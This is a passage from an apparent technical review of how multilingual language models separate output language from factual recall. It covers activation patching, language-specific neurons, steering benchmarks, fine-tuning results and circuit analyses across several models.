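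Qian and Scherrer compared two tasks, and in Gemma 3 content began to matter at the same layer in both. This supports the idea that content begins to matter at a fixed depth, but it doesn't show whether language does so earlier or later, because the answers in the reading test were the letters A to D, which don't belong to any particular language. A direct test would have one model translate and recall facts in the same languages, with prompts that state the output language equally clearly in both tasks.

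### Word order before vocabulary

"Output language" may combine several things that a model determines at different depths. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) studied word order separately from vocabulary in translation. French usually puts an adjective after its noun, and Dutch puts it before. In the receiver prompt, the model had to translate "I saw the green car" into French, and the translation stopped at "J'ai vu la", so the next word should be "voiture" (car). In the donor prompt, it had to translate "I saw the red chair" into Dutch, and the translation stopped at "Ik zag de", so the next word should be "rode" (red).

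As the team patched later and later layers of Llama 3 8B, the favoured next word changed in three steps:

| Patch from layer | Favoured next word | What it takes from the Dutch prompt |
|---|---|---|
| before 14 | "voiture" (French for "car") | nothing |
| 14 | "verte" (French for "green") | word order |
| 17 | "groene" (Dutch for "green") | word order and language |
| 19 | "rode" (Dutch for "red") | word order, language and content |

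The same sequence appeared in eight of nine combinations of three models and three sentence types. The other two sentence types tested verb-object order and the position of verbs like "must". The exception was Llama 3 on verb-object order, where word order and language peaked at the same layer. The evidence for a separate word-order stage is the weakest part of the result. Patching raised the probability of words like "verte" by at most 10 percentage points on average, and by almost nothing in mGPT, the smallest model. The test also measures only the next word, so a vector that meant "an adjective comes next" would give the same result as one that represented Dutch word order more generally.

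In Llama 3 and Aya Expanse, a single attention head had an outsized effect on word order. Replacing its output with its average output for another target language affected the choice between noun and adjective more when the two languages had different word orders, and it didn't make words from the other language more likely. The effect was still small, and it disappeared in both models when the prompt in which the output was replaced had German as its target language.

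A logit lens result also bears on the pivot view. When Llama 3 translated "roten Apfel" from German into French, its middle layers favoured "apple" over "red", although "red" would come first in English. The English words appeared in French order, so the model wasn't producing an English phrase and then translating it.

In Agarwal's measurements of Llama 3 8B, which covered facts as well as tasks such as plurals and past tenses, the relation takes control at the last token at layer 10 and the specific answer at layer 20. In the translation example, the language takes control at layer 17, which fits the predicted order of relation, language and object. The comparison is only rough, because the prompts differ and the layer for the relation ranges from 4 to 14 depending on the threshold. The layer for the answer ranges only from 18 to 20.

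### English as the only donor

Every vector that Fierro and colleagues transplanted came from an English prompt. Their test therefore shows when English reaches the last token, and the English default that Qian and Scherrer found suggests that English may be a special case. In their three models, the stages began at these layers:

| Model | English default | Content | Choice between related languages |
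|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | layer 16 | layer 17 | layer 24 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | layer 18 | layer 19 | layer 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | layer 13 | layer 14 | layer 24 |

If factual recall works the same way, "Berlin" in the question about Germany shows only that the English default comes before the object. With a Spanish donor and a Russian receiver, the object might come first. Testing this requires only a different donor.

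In translation, the language also came before the concept when Dumas and colleagues used an Italian donor, and again with the Dutch donor above, which suggests that the order isn't specific to English. Those experiments measured only the next word, whereas Qian and Scherrer changed one vector and let the model write a whole sentence. At each new token, the model can attend to the original request for Norwegian again and undo a switch to Swedish, particularly if the first word is the same in both languages. This could explain why the switch between related languages looked late and weak, but this is a guess.

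Studies that use the logit lens also suggest that the output language enters late. *Lost in Multilinguality* (2025) tracks how high the correct answer to a factual question ranks, layer by layer, in English and in the language of the prompt. At first, both versions rise together. In later layers, the English version falls while the other keeps rising. The researchers conclude that the model first extracts the answer in a language-independent form and then in the target language.

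The two methods measure different things, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the patching result. Patching detects an instruction to answer in Spanish as soon as later layers can act on it, while the lens detects the language only when Spanish words score higher than English ones. A vector could contain the instruction at layer 17, but the lens could still score "Vienna" and "Viena" about equally until later layers act on it. The lens could then show a language-neutral object even though the output language was already settled. Patching is stronger evidence about order here because it tests what the model does with the vector.

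### Swapping layers between stages of training

Studying a model during training is another way to separate the parts of this process. In *Copy First, Translate Later*, Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026) trained a new model with 1.7 billion parameters and 24 layers on nine languages, with English making up half of the text. They saved a copy every 185 million tokens and tested how well each copy translated single words.

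Early in training, the model mostly copied words instead of translating them. Some mistakes were in the right output language but had the wrong meaning. For example, when asked to translate German "irrtümlich" (mistaken) into French, the model copied "irr" and completed it as "irréparable" (irreparable). It first translated words that shared no tokens with their translations after about 11 billion tokens of training. In the final model, the logit lens showed candidates in different languages separating only from layer 16 onwards.

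To find out when each part of the model matured, the team divided it into a bottom block (layers 0 to 9), a middle block (10 to 15) and a top block (16 to 23). They combined the middle block from an earlier copy of the model with the bottom and top blocks from the final one, without further training. If the middle block had already matured in the earlier copy, the combined model should translate well even though the earlier copy couldn't.

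The combined model reached 90 percent of the final model's accuracy when its middle block came from 18.8 billion tokens into training, about the halfway point, and 98 percent when the block came from 25 billion tokens in. The unmodified copies from those stages did worse. The middle layers therefore learned most of what they contribute to translation before the whole model could use it. This fits the idea of a shared stage between the layers that process the input language and the layers that produce the output language.

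During the first half of training, combining the final bottom and middle blocks with a top block from an earlier copy worked about as well. The middle block therefore wasn't clearly ahead of the top one, and the layers that put a concept into the output language don't seem to have been the main obstacle. Every combination that included the final bottom block improved translation at least somewhat, while the final middle block alone did not. This suggests that the early copies were limited mostly by how they processed the input. Final accuracy was only 32.1 percent, and training had not converged. The task also tested vocabulary again, so facts could follow a different schedule.

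### The facts that never entered the experiment

Fierro and colleagues analysed only facts that the model already recalled correctly in the language of the prompt. This makes sense for tracing a mechanism, because when the answer is wrong, it is unclear what the patch should change. But it excludes many facts, and far more in some languages than in others. EuroLLM correctly recalled 56 percent of the facts in English, 46 percent in Spanish, 30 percent in Ukrainian, 21 percent in Korean and 2 percent in Hebrew. The order of relation, language and object therefore describes only successful recall, and the Korean results cover about a fifth of the facts.

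The remaining facts are also likely to be famous, and famous facts can't be used to distinguish between the shared-store and language-by-language views. A fact that the model could recall only in Spanish would never enter the English half of the data.

Failed recall might also follow a different route. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) explains that, for a prompt about Thailand's official religion, the lens should first show "religion" at the last token and then "Buddhism" in its place. With prompts in other languages, the relation sometimes doesn't appear there. Analyzing only correct answers would underestimate how often the relation is missing.

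Qian and Scherrer partly avoid the problem by patching vectors from successful runs into failing ones. But they include an item only if the model succeeds with it in at least one language, and the successful run can supply the answer along with everything else. So even when a patch fixes the failing run, we can't tell which missing piece caused the failure.

The experiments with Spanish receivers suggest a more informative version. For some languages, patching in an English vector from the middle layers made the correct answer in the receiver's language more probable. At those layers the vector carried the relation but no object, so it improved the request without supplying the answer. An experimenter could patch the same kind of vector into Spanish questions that the model gets wrong but can answer in English. If the model then answered "Berlín" when asked for the capital of Germany, the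 Spanish prompt had failed to produce a clear request for the capital. If it didn't, the fault would more likely be in what the model had retrieved for "Alemania", or in the later step that turns the result into Spanish.

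## Whether some components set the output language and nothing else

The patching experiments moved whole vectors, so they leave open whether fact and language have separate components. If they do, altering only the components for language should change the output language and leave the facts intact. (Whether the components that carry facts are shared across languages is the subject of the next section.)

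Testing whether a component sets only the output language requires measuring both the output language and factual accuracy. Suppose an intervention makes a model answer a Spanish question in English but also makes it name Lyon as the capital of France. A study that measured only the language would count this as a success. Many of the studies below measured only the language, or the language and the general quality of the text.

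### Neurons that prefer one language

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, proposed a measure called LAPE, short for "language activation probability entropy". They ran a model on text in several languages and recorded how often each neuron was active in each. If a neuron is active on a share $p_\ell$ of the tokens in language $\ell$, then

$$q_\ell = \frac{p_\ell}{\sum_{k} p_k}, \qquad \text{LAPE} = -\sum_{\ell} q_\ell \log q_\ell$$

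This is the same entropy that the cross-layer transcoder study computed for features, so a low value means that the neuron is active mostly in one language. Here are two invented neurons:

| Neuron | Active on English tokens | Active on Spanish tokens | Active on Korean tokens | LAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| selective | 2% | 46% | 2% | 0.33 |
| unselective | 30% | 40% | 30% | 1.09 |

The highest possible entropy for three languages is $\log 3$, or about 1.10. Tang and colleagues kept the neurons with the lowest entropy and discarded those that were rarely active in any language. To change the output language, they set the old language's neurons to zero and the new language's neurons to their average activation.

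LAPE describes when a neuron is active, not what it does. A neuron that responds to the names of Spanish villages would be active mostly in Spanish text and would get a low score, although it carries content. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?*, selected neurons by their effect instead. They set a neuron $n$ to zero and measured how far this moved the model's internal vector $h$ for a text $x$:

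$$I(n, x) = \lVert h_{\setminus n}(x) - h(x) \rVert$$

Zhao and colleagues count a neuron as Spanish if it matters consistently for Spanish texts but not for texts in other languages. They searched the attention layers as well as the MLPs, and setting the selected neurons to zero suppressed the corresponding language. Requiring a consistent effect should exclude the neuron for Spanish villages, but not one that handles Spanish verb endings.

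Both methods are now mainly of historical interest, although researchers still use LAPE as a baseline. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) tested the neurons that LAPE selects in Llama 3.1 8B. Setting its English neurons to zero did not measurably worsen the model's predictions of English text. Zeroing the English neurons found by a newer method raised the negative log-likelihood of English by 1.47 on Wikipedia text and by 1.87 on a collection of translated sentences. LAPE also failed to identify the neurons for Chinese. Of the neurons that the newer method linked to Chinese, 93.3 percent were also linked to one or two other languages, and more than half belonged to a group shared with Japanese.

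Chinese and Japanese share many characters, so some of these neurons may respond to the script rather than to either language. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) supports this idea. The researchers selected language neurons in two Llama models twice, once with normal text and once with shuffled text. They then set different groups of these neurons to zero and compared the damage with that from zeroing the same number of random neurons. Removing the neurons selected both times did the most damage, and the model's Hindi broke down at the level of spelling. Removing those selected only with normal text did less damage and even made English and French text easier for the model to predict.

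Neither study measured facts in these tests. They measured how well the model predicts text, which is closer to fluency than to output language.

### Making a model answer in another language

*CLaS-Bench* (2026) compares methods for changing the output language directly. It has 70 open-ended questions in 32 languages, with translations corrected by native speakers. Each method had to make the model answer in a target language, whatever the language of the question. A language detector measured *forcing*, the share of answers in the target language. Another model, Qwen3 8B, rated the *relevance* of each answer from 0 to 2, with instructions to ignore its language. The steering score is the harmonic mean of forcing $F$ and relevance $R$:

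$$S = \frac{2FR}{F + R}$$

The most successful method with Llama 3.1 8B was also one of the simplest. It averages the residual stream over 10 million tokens of text in each language and takes the difference $\Delta$ between the target and source averages. It then adds a vector of length $\alpha$ in that direction:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

The table gives the averages over all 32 target languages.

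| Method | Forcing (%) | Relevance (%) | Steering score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages, residual stream | 83.5 | 85.5 | 84.5 |
| LAPE neurons | 80.2 | 80.0 | 80.1 |
| Instruction in English | 54.8 | 88.5 | 67.7 |
| Instruction in the target language | 53.5 | 90.4 | 67.3 |
| Direction from a trained classifier | 34.0 | 85.2 | 48.6 |
| Difference of averages, sparse-autoencoder features | 29.5 | 74.3 | 42.3 |
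| Linear discriminant analysis | 13.9 | 79.3 | 23.6 |
| Principal components | 48.6 | 8.9 | 15.1 |

In the last row, steering with principal components changed the language almost as often as an instruction did, but it left few usable answers, so forcing the language isn't enough.

How well steering preserved meaning depended on the language. When the difference of averages steered Llama towards French, relevance was 94.8 percent, about the same as with an English instruction to answer in French. It was 81.8 percent for Korean and 77.2 percent for Turkish, compared with more than 92 percent with an instruction. This comparison makes the instructions look better than they were, because Llama often ignored them and answered in the language of the question. Many of the relevant answers it gave with an instruction therefore involved no change of language.

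The ranking also depends on the model. Aya Expanse 8B followed instructions well, and an English instruction gave it a steering score of 90.2, higher than any intervention on its internal vectors. Even in Llama, the difference of averages produced Maltese in only 8.7 percent of answers, although the model could write Maltese and did so in 94.8 percent of answers when instructed in English.

The LAPE result is more relevant to whether separate components exist than the best score is, because a vector added to the residual stream can change the language even if every neuron contributes to both language and content. The LAPE intervention changed only a few percent of the neurons and worked almost as well. It worked better when it also set the neurons of other languages to zero. This may explain why it could make Llama answer in English 99.5 percent of the time, even though LAPE's English neurons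 seem to do so little. With the other languages' neurons switched off, the model may fall back on its default language.

Four analyses of Llama's 32 layers placed most language-specific information in the second half. LAPE neurons were most common in layers 24 to 28, for example, and the vectors for different languages were furthest apart in layers 22 to 32. But steering also worked in early layers and needed less strength there. Early steering scored above 80 at a strength of 1, while the best strength at layer 20 was 5. Strong steering ruined the text when applied to early layers but not late ones, which *CLaS-Bench* interprets as a sign that late layers encode language in a more modular way. A simpler possible explanation is that residual-stream vectors usually grow longer from layer to layer, so adding a steering vector of fixed length changes them proportionally less in later layers.

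Information about language can therefore be easiest to detect in late layers even when the model also uses it in other layers. This fits the earlier findings that early features changed the output language in Claude 3.5 Haiku, while late-layer transcoder features did so in smaller models.

None of these scores measures factual accuracy. Qwen3 judged whether an answer was related to the question, coherent and useful, so a fluent answer with a false date could get full marks. Many of the questions, such as how to introduce oneself as a medieval knight at a royal banquet, have no factual answer.

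### What happens to the facts

*ReCoVeR the Target Language* (2025) measured the accuracy of answers. An earlier steering method, LSI, reduced the number of answers in the wrong language, but it also lowered accuracy on the question set MultiQ by 4 percentage points in a Gemma model and almost 12 in a Llama model. The paper's own method, ReCoVeR, generally kept models in the right language at least as well as LSI, and accuracy on MultiQ rose for Gemma and Qwen. A trained version of ReCoVeR raised accuracy by 9 points for Gemma and 5 for Qwen.

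The results for ReCoVeR show that at least some of the loss with LSI came from the method rather than from entanglement between language and facts. A crude intervention can damage facts that have nothing to do with language, so one intervention that leaves facts intact is more informative than several that damage them.

The gains in accuracy are harder to interpret. If steering changed only the output language, accuracy should stay the same. It might have risen because the scoring penalized right answers in the wrong language, or because the steered model recalled more facts. Even when average accuracy is stable, a model could have lost some facts and gained others.

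In a second test, Llama 3.1 performed about the same on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, with ReCoVeR's steering as without it. This held in German, Spanish, Indonesian, Swahili and Chinese. The model only had to choose the correct option, so the result shows that steering preserved the knowledge needed for that choice, but not that the model could state the fact in the new language.

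### Many neurons and no single switch

Methods that alter hundreds of neurons at once can't show whether a few of them account for most of the effect. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined neurons one by one. They found that about 200 neurons could explain nearly all of Llama 3.1 8B's behaviour on a test of subject-verb agreement, although many researchers had considered single neurons too hard to interpret. The same analysis needs about as many sparse-autoencoder features.

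The team then asked the instruction-tuned version of the model for the opposites of six words in nine languages and estimated how much each neuron contributed to each answer. To find language neurons, they calculated

$$\text{AUROC}(n) = P\big(A_n(x^{+}) > A_n(x^{-})\big)$$

Here $A_n$ is the contribution of neuron $n$, $x^{+}$ is a random prompt in one language, say Hindi, and $x^{-}$ is a random prompt in any other. A value of 0.5 means the neuron's contribution doesn't distinguish Hindi prompts from the others, and a value near 0 or 1 means it distinguishes them almost perfectly.

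Hundreds of neurons identified a language in this way, and tens identified a concept such as "hot" or a scale such as temperature. One neuron in the last layer accounted for 24 percent of the measured contribution in Hindi prompts and none in the others. Language neurons occurred at every depth but were most common in the final layers, whereas concept neurons were in the early and middle layers. Arora and colleagues found no single neuron that controls the output language. They suggest that different language neurons may have different roles, such as producing one part of speech in one language.

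Language and concept neurons are largely in different layers, which is some evidence for separate components. However, the method would miss neurons that combine the two. For example, a neuron that contributes only when the answer is the French word "grand" would be active for one of the six French prompts. It would score only about 0.58 for French, so it would not count as a language neuron, and it would not count as a concept neuron either. The experiment also tested vocabulary, not facts, and the team reports no attempt to change the output language by steering the language neurons.

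Sparse-autoencoder features may come closer to controlling only the output language. *CLaS-Bench* describes an experiment by Chou and colleagues (2025) in which changing one feature in the middle or late layers switched the output to a chosen language in up to 90 percent of cases. The change preserved the meaning, but that is a weaker requirement than getting the facts right.

### A feature that starts translation

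A feature can change the output language without being a language feature. In *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) looked for features that make a model begin to translate. They searched in four settings with different combinations of English, Chinese and Japanese, and kept only the features they found in all four. This left 22 features in Gemma 2 2B and 22 in Gemma 3 4B. They then doubled each feature's activation or set it to zero.

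In each model, only one of the 22 features consistently improved translation when doubled and harmed it when removed. Doubling the Gemma 2 feature raised COMET, a measure of translation quality, by between 1.0 and 7.5 points in all 23 tested combinations of source, target and instruction language. The Gemma 3 feature had smaller but mostly similar effects across the same combinations. The other features were active in the same settings but had weak or inconsistent effects.

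When Gemma 2 translated from English into Chinese, 35.6 percent of its outputs failed a check for the target language. The share rose to 52.9 percent with one feature removed and fell to 21.9 percent with that feature doubled. Without the feature, the model often stopped translating and commented on the text in English instead. The output language changed because the task had changed, so these figures don't show that the feature selects Chinese. It also doesn't seem to be a general multilingual feature, since doubling it had little effect on summaries or on finding names in a text.

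One of the features that Nguyen and colleagues set aside may have more to do with output language. Removing it from Gemma 2's last layer lowered COMET scores by about 9 to 12 points for translation into Chinese or Japanese, but raised them by 3 points for translation into English. Doubling it lowered the score for translation into English by almost 20 points. We would expect this pattern from a feature that promotes Chinese and Japanese text. However, doubling it also made translation into those languages worse.

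The study measured translation quality and output language, not factual accuracy. Its main lesson is that a component being active in settings where a behaviour occurs is weak evidence that it produces that behaviour, and this also applies to language neurons.

### Changing the default language

An output language can come from the prompt or from the model's default. Saha, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tried to change the default of Llama 3 8B from English to Hindi or Spanish with a method they call Neural FOXP2. They measured the default with prompts that don't specify a language. If $M_{\text{Hindi}}$ is the total probability of all Hindi tokens and $M_{\text{English}}$ that of all English tokens, then Hindi's advantage is

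$$\Delta M = M_{\text{Hindi}} - M_{\text{English}}$$

averaged over the first three tokens of the answer. They trained a sparse autoencoder for each layer and selected features that were more active in Hindi than in English versions of the same prompt, and that also raised $\Delta M$ when strengthened. In a band of early-to-middle layers, they then shifted these features towards their typical Hindi values and reduced the part associated with the English default.

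| Intervention | Hindi's advantage over English |
|---|---|
| none | −0.55 |
| equally many random features | −0.49 |
| same edit in other layers | −0.34 |
| instruction to answer in Hindi | −0.23 |
| full method | +0.30 |

The results for Spanish were similar, and the Hindi edit hardly made Spanish more likely, so the features are not just a signal for "not English". Because the edit both strengthens Hindi and weakens English, it can't show whether English is the default because of a signal in its favour or because other languages lack one.

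According to the abstract, the method improved question answering, translation and other tasks in both languages. In the main comparison, however, the overall task score fell slightly, by 0.01, compared with a fall of 0.06 with an instruction. Because this score combines several tasks, it doesn't show whether factual accuracy stayed the same.

### Right answers in the wrong language

Models also answer in the wrong language without any intervention on their internal vectors, and these mistakes can show whether they still recall the fact. Rahmati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) measured this in *CoCo-CoLa* (short for "correct concept, correct language") with questions that models had to answer from memory. If the right answer to a French question is "Allemagne", an ordinary test might mark both "Germany" and "Italie" as wrong, even though "Germany" is the correct concept in the wrong language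 and "Italie" is the wrong concept in French.

The CoCo-CoLa ratio is the share of correct answers that are in the language of the question. For French questions, if $N_{\text{fr}}$ is the number of correct answers in French and $N_{\text{en}}$ the number in English, it is

$$\text{CoCo-CoLa} = \frac{N_{\text{fr}}}{N_{\text{fr}} + N_{\text{en}}}$$

To calculate it, the team left out questions whose answers are spelled the same in both languages. They fine-tuned four models on questions in English or in another language, then tested both versions of each model in the other language. The test questions covered different facts from the training questions, so the models had to rely mainly on what they had learned in pretraining. The table shows the results for Gemma 3 4B. Answers counted as correct in either the question's language or English.

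| Language of the questions | Accuracy after English training (%) | Ratio after English training (%) | Accuracy after training in the question's language (%) | Ratio after training in the question's language (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 65.2 | 19.2 | 63.2 | 90.1 |
| German | 64.6 | 15.2 | 60.2 | 92.6 |
| Hindi | 47.8 | 9.4 | 49.7 | 97.2 |
| Italian | 63.0 | 14.8 | 68.0 | 91.1 |
| Portuguese | 63.8 | 15.0 | 61.2 | 90.7 |
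| Spanish | 65.9 | 14.7 | 60.7 | 91.4 |

On the French questions, the English-trained model found slightly more of the right answers than the French-trained model, but it stated most of them in English. A test that accepted only French answers would give the English-trained model about 13 percent and the French-trained model 57 percent, making it look as though the English-trained model knew far fewer facts in French.

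The output language changed almost completely, while accuracy changed by at most about 5 points. If finding a fact and expressing it in French were a single process, a model that failed to produce French should often have failed to find the fact too. The result is good evidence that fact recall and output language can vary independently, and unlike most of the steering experiments, it concerns facts.

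The fine-tuning result is weaker evidence for the other two senses of "separable". Fine-tuning changes many weights, so the result doesn't identify components that affect only the language. It also doesn't show that French and English questions use the same store. A model would answer "Germany" if it recalled facts in English and then failed to translate them, but also if it had separate stores and used the English one for a French question.

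Rahmati and colleagues also compared which questions the models answered correctly after training in different languages. On average, both versions got right about 60 percent of the questions that at least one got right. If two models each answered 45 percent of the questions correctly and their answers were unrelated, the overlap would be 29 percent. The real overlap is much larger, but some of it must come from easy questions that any model would answer correctly.

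To find out which layers matter for the output language, the team continued training only some layers of the English-trained models on questions in another language. Training the final layers raised the CoCo-CoLa ratio most and brought accuracy in the new language close to that of full training. Training the early layers helped less. In a further test, training the final layers on only 200 examples per language brought the average ratio of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B to about 87 percent.

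The team concludes that the final layers are crucial in determining the output language. But they count 6 of 16 layers as final in the smallest model, and about half of the layers in Llama 3.1 8B. These layers probably include attention heads that extract facts as well as layers that choose words. Most of the languages are also closely related, and all but Hindi use the Latin alphabet.

Training can correct a behaviour in layers other than those where it originates, a problem that also complicates knowledge editing. For example, training the final layers could teach them to override a choice of English made earlier. Saha and colleagues changed the default language by editing early-to-middle layers, so interventions outside the final layers can also change the output language.

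## Whether the components that carry facts are shared across languages

Setting a model's Spanish neurons to zero can damage its Spanish, but doesn't show where the model stores facts. If facts and language have separate components, some components should carry the same fact in several languages. Removing them should stop the model from recalling the fact, but leave it able to write in those languages.

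Researchers first reported shared components in older models. *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023) described "language-independent knowledge neurons" and found that different neurons could store the same fact. *Tracing the Roots of Facts in Multilingual Language Models* (2024) found that some facts in mBERT, an early multilingual model, activated similar neurons across languages, while others had separate neurons in each. More recent studies trace how neurons and attention heads work together, and use that to explain why a model answers correctly in one language but not in another.

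### From Anna Faris to Washington

When asked in English for the capital of the actress Anna Faris's country of citizenship, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answers "Washington". When asked in Italian, it misidentifies her as Canadian and answers "Toronto", which is not Canada's capital. In *Bridging the Language Gap*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of such errors. They translated about 82,000 two-step questions like this one from English into seven other languages and traced the components behind the answers to 100 of them.

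Activation patching would need a separate run for every component, and the model has hundreds of thousands of neurons. Sun and colleagues used *attribution patching*, which estimates all the effects at once. It compares a reference run $x_r$ that gives the right answer with a run $x_c$ that gives a wrong one. Let $f$ be the logit of the right answer minus that of the wrong one. After a patch, the share of the gap that has closed is

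$$M = \frac{f(x_{\text{patched}}) - f(x_c)}{f(x_r) - f(x_c)}$$

For a component $n$ with activation $a_n$, the estimated effect of copying that activation from the reference run is

$$A(n) \approx \frac{\partial M}{\partial a_n}\,\big(a_n(x_r) - a_n(x_c)\big)$$

Suppose a neuron's activation is 2 in the English run and 0.5 in the Italian run, and $M$ rises by 0.1 for each unit of activation. Copying the English value into the Italian run should then close about 15 percent of the gap. This estimate assumes that $M$ rises linearly with activation, which is only roughly true.

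The team built a map of the computation, or *circuit*, in three steps:

1. They scored every neuron and attention head by its direct effect on the answer.
2. For each high-scoring component, they scored the earlier components that feed into it, kept those above a threshold, and repeated this back to the input.
3. For each important head, they found the token it drew on most and traced what had made the head attend to that token.

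The researchers collected the words each neuron promotes and the texts that activate it most. GPT-4o used these to write a short description of each neuron, and the researchers grouped neurons with similar descriptions. One neuron in layer 24 promotes "Washington" and its Chinese equivalent, and is active just before the city's name in English, Italian and Spanish texts. Another, in layer 21, represents the United States in several languages.

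Seven of the ten most important heads were the same in English, Chinese, Japanese and Arabic, but the neurons overlapped much less. The study grouped 238 important neurons by the languages in which they mattered, and no group had more than 39 members, so at most about a sixth of the neurons mattered in every language. That is a small share if all languages are supposed to use the same store of facts.

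Switching off 50 of the circuit's neurons, or the 40 most important heads, reduced accuracy from over 80 percent to almost zero. Switching off the same number of random components had little effect. In the reverse test, the team switched off the model's neurons, and restoring only 500 from the circuit that produces "Washington" brought accuracy back to over 60 percent.

They also changed the Italian run directly by strengthening the group of neurons for America and suppressing the group for Canada, which made the model answer "Washington". In another experiment, they activated neurons specific to Chinese and suppressed those specific to Italian, and the model answered an Italian question correctly in Chinese. This is close to the experiment imagined at the start, with different neurons controlling the fact and the output language, but it is a single example.

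### A failure of access?

Sun and colleagues conclude that the model stores facts in shared neurons and that errors arise when attention heads fail to reach them. One head picks up information from the America group in English but from the Canada group in Italian.

Correcting the Italian answer supports only part of this conclusion. The question has two steps, from Anna Faris to the United States and from there to Washington. The model failed at the first step, and the experimenters supplied that step's result by strengthening the America neurons. This shows that the second step works in the Italian run, but the correction would have worked even if the model had stored Faris's citizenship only for English.

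If the facts are present in the model and only the attention heads cause the errors, training those heads should improve answers in every language. To check this, the team also trained different parts of the model on 2,000 Japanese questions and tested it on new questions in all eight languages.

| Part trained | Accuracy in Japanese (%) | Average over eight languages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 10.0 | 15.3 |
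| whole model | 22.4 | 15.2 |
| 100 lowest-ranked heads | 17.1 | 17.6 |
| 40 highest-ranked heads | 20.3 | 18.6 |

Training the most important heads helped most on average and largely preserved the model's general abilities. The model's English score on the MMLU exam stayed at about 74 percent, whereas training the whole model reduced it to 6 percent. Training the 100 lowest-ranked heads produced about two thirds as much average gain. Much of the improvement therefore doesn't depend on repairing the heads that the circuit analysis identified, although the lower-ranked group was larger. The best version still got more than four fifths of the answers wrong. Poorly directed attention may explain some errors, but this experiment doesn't show that it explains most of them.

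### Comparing languages that succeed with languages that fail

In Qwen2.5-7B, every MLP neuron takes part in processing every token. Many larger models are *mixture-of-experts* models, in which each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, instead of one large one. A small network called the router scores the experts for each token and selects a few. If the router gives expert $e$ the weight $p_e$, the layer adds

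$$m = \sum_{e \,\in\, \text{selected}} p_e\, E_e(x)$$

where $E_e(x)$ is the expert's output for the vector $x$. Experts are larger units than neurons, and the router's choices show which of them the model used.

In *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026) used these choices to look for facts in two such models, GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each has 128 selectable experts per layer, about 6,000 in all, and uses eight per layer for each token. Their method, XICI, relies on questions that a model answers correctly in some languages but not in others. For example, when asked in Romanian which species people first associate with making stone tools, the model correctly answered "Homo habilis".

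For each question and language, the team averaged each expert's weight over all the tokens. They then subtracted the expert's average weight for all questions in that language, so that an expert for Romanian in general would not stand out. They used a Mann–Whitney test to identify experts that tended to rank higher in the languages in which the model answered correctly. They ignored the first and last layers, removed experts that were prominent for many questions, and kept at most 25 experts per question.

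They then blocked the router from choosing these experts and asked the question again in every language. The questions came from ECLeKTic and two other collections, in 12 to 42 languages.

| Measure | GLM-4.5-Air | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions for which XICI found experts | 381 | 325 |
| Average number of experts per question | 20.4 | 16.7 |
| Correct answers lost without these experts (%) | 48.0 | 35.5 |
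| Correct answers lost without another question's experts (%) | 7.3 | 7.4 |
| Correct answers lost without random experts (%) | 5.0 | 4.4 |
| Questions no longer answered correctly in any language | 69 | 38 |

The comparison with another question's experts matters most. The models kept more than 92 percent of their other answers, which suggests that the blocked experts were not needed for reading Romanian or for answering questions in general. This is better evidence than the neuron experiment that removing components for a fact can leave the language intact, although the study measured only whether answers were correct, not how well they were written.

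The result is also biased towards sharing, because an expert passes the test by being prominent across the languages in which the model answers correctly. XICI can therefore hardly find experts that hold a fact for one language alone, and with the 12 languages of ECLeKTic it can't find any. If a model answers correctly only in German, an expert has a 1 in 12 chance (about 0.08) of ranking highest in German by luck, which is above the study's limit of 0.05. The ECLeKTic data therefore excludes the facts that matter most to the language-by-language view.

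Bandarkar and colleagues don't claim that the experts store the facts. Making the router choose them more often didn't help the model answer in the languages where it had failed, perhaps because the experts also depend on information from earlier layers. The method also worked with differently worded English questions, though less well. Blocking the experts found this way reduced GLM's correct answers by 34.5 percent, compared with 50.1 percent for experts found by comparing languages on the same collection. XICI may therefore detect whether the model has identified what the question is about, which can vary even within English.

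### Neurons for a relation

A component can be used to recall many facts and still be specific to one kind of knowledge. In *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons tied to a relation, such as the one between a company and its chief executive, regardless of which company the prompt names. They studied 12 relations in two Llama 2 models. For each relation, they selected the 3,000 neurons whose activation best distinguished English prompts about it from prompts about other relations, or about 0.4 percent of the MLP neurons in the smaller model.

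They then set these neurons to zero and tested facts about subjects they hadn't used to select the neurons. Accuracy fell for most relations, whereas zeroing random neurons made little difference. Some relations depended on very few neurons. Zeroing only 50 lowered accuracy from 80 to 50 percent on questions about which constellation a star belongs to. But for almost every relation, some answers stayed correct even with all 3,000 neurons zeroed, and these tended to involve facts that occur more often in a large collection of training text.

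Liu and colleagues translated the test questions into German, Spanish, French, Chinese and Japanese and zeroed the same neurons in the smaller model. Accuracy fell in nearly all cases, even though they had chosen the neurons using only English prompts. They take this as a sign that the model translates its input into English before solving the task. The result would be the same if the model represented the request in a form not tied to any language. This explanation would also fit the finding by Fierro and colleagues that information about the relation can reach the last token before information about the output language does.

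A model can share relation neurons across languages and still store each fact separately. In the imaginary model with two tables, $f_{\text{English}}(s, r)$ and $f_{\text{Spanish}}(s, r)$ could both use the same representation of $r$. Removing the representation of "capital of" would then impair answers about capitals in both languages, even though each language had its own entry for France.

### What two circuits can have in common

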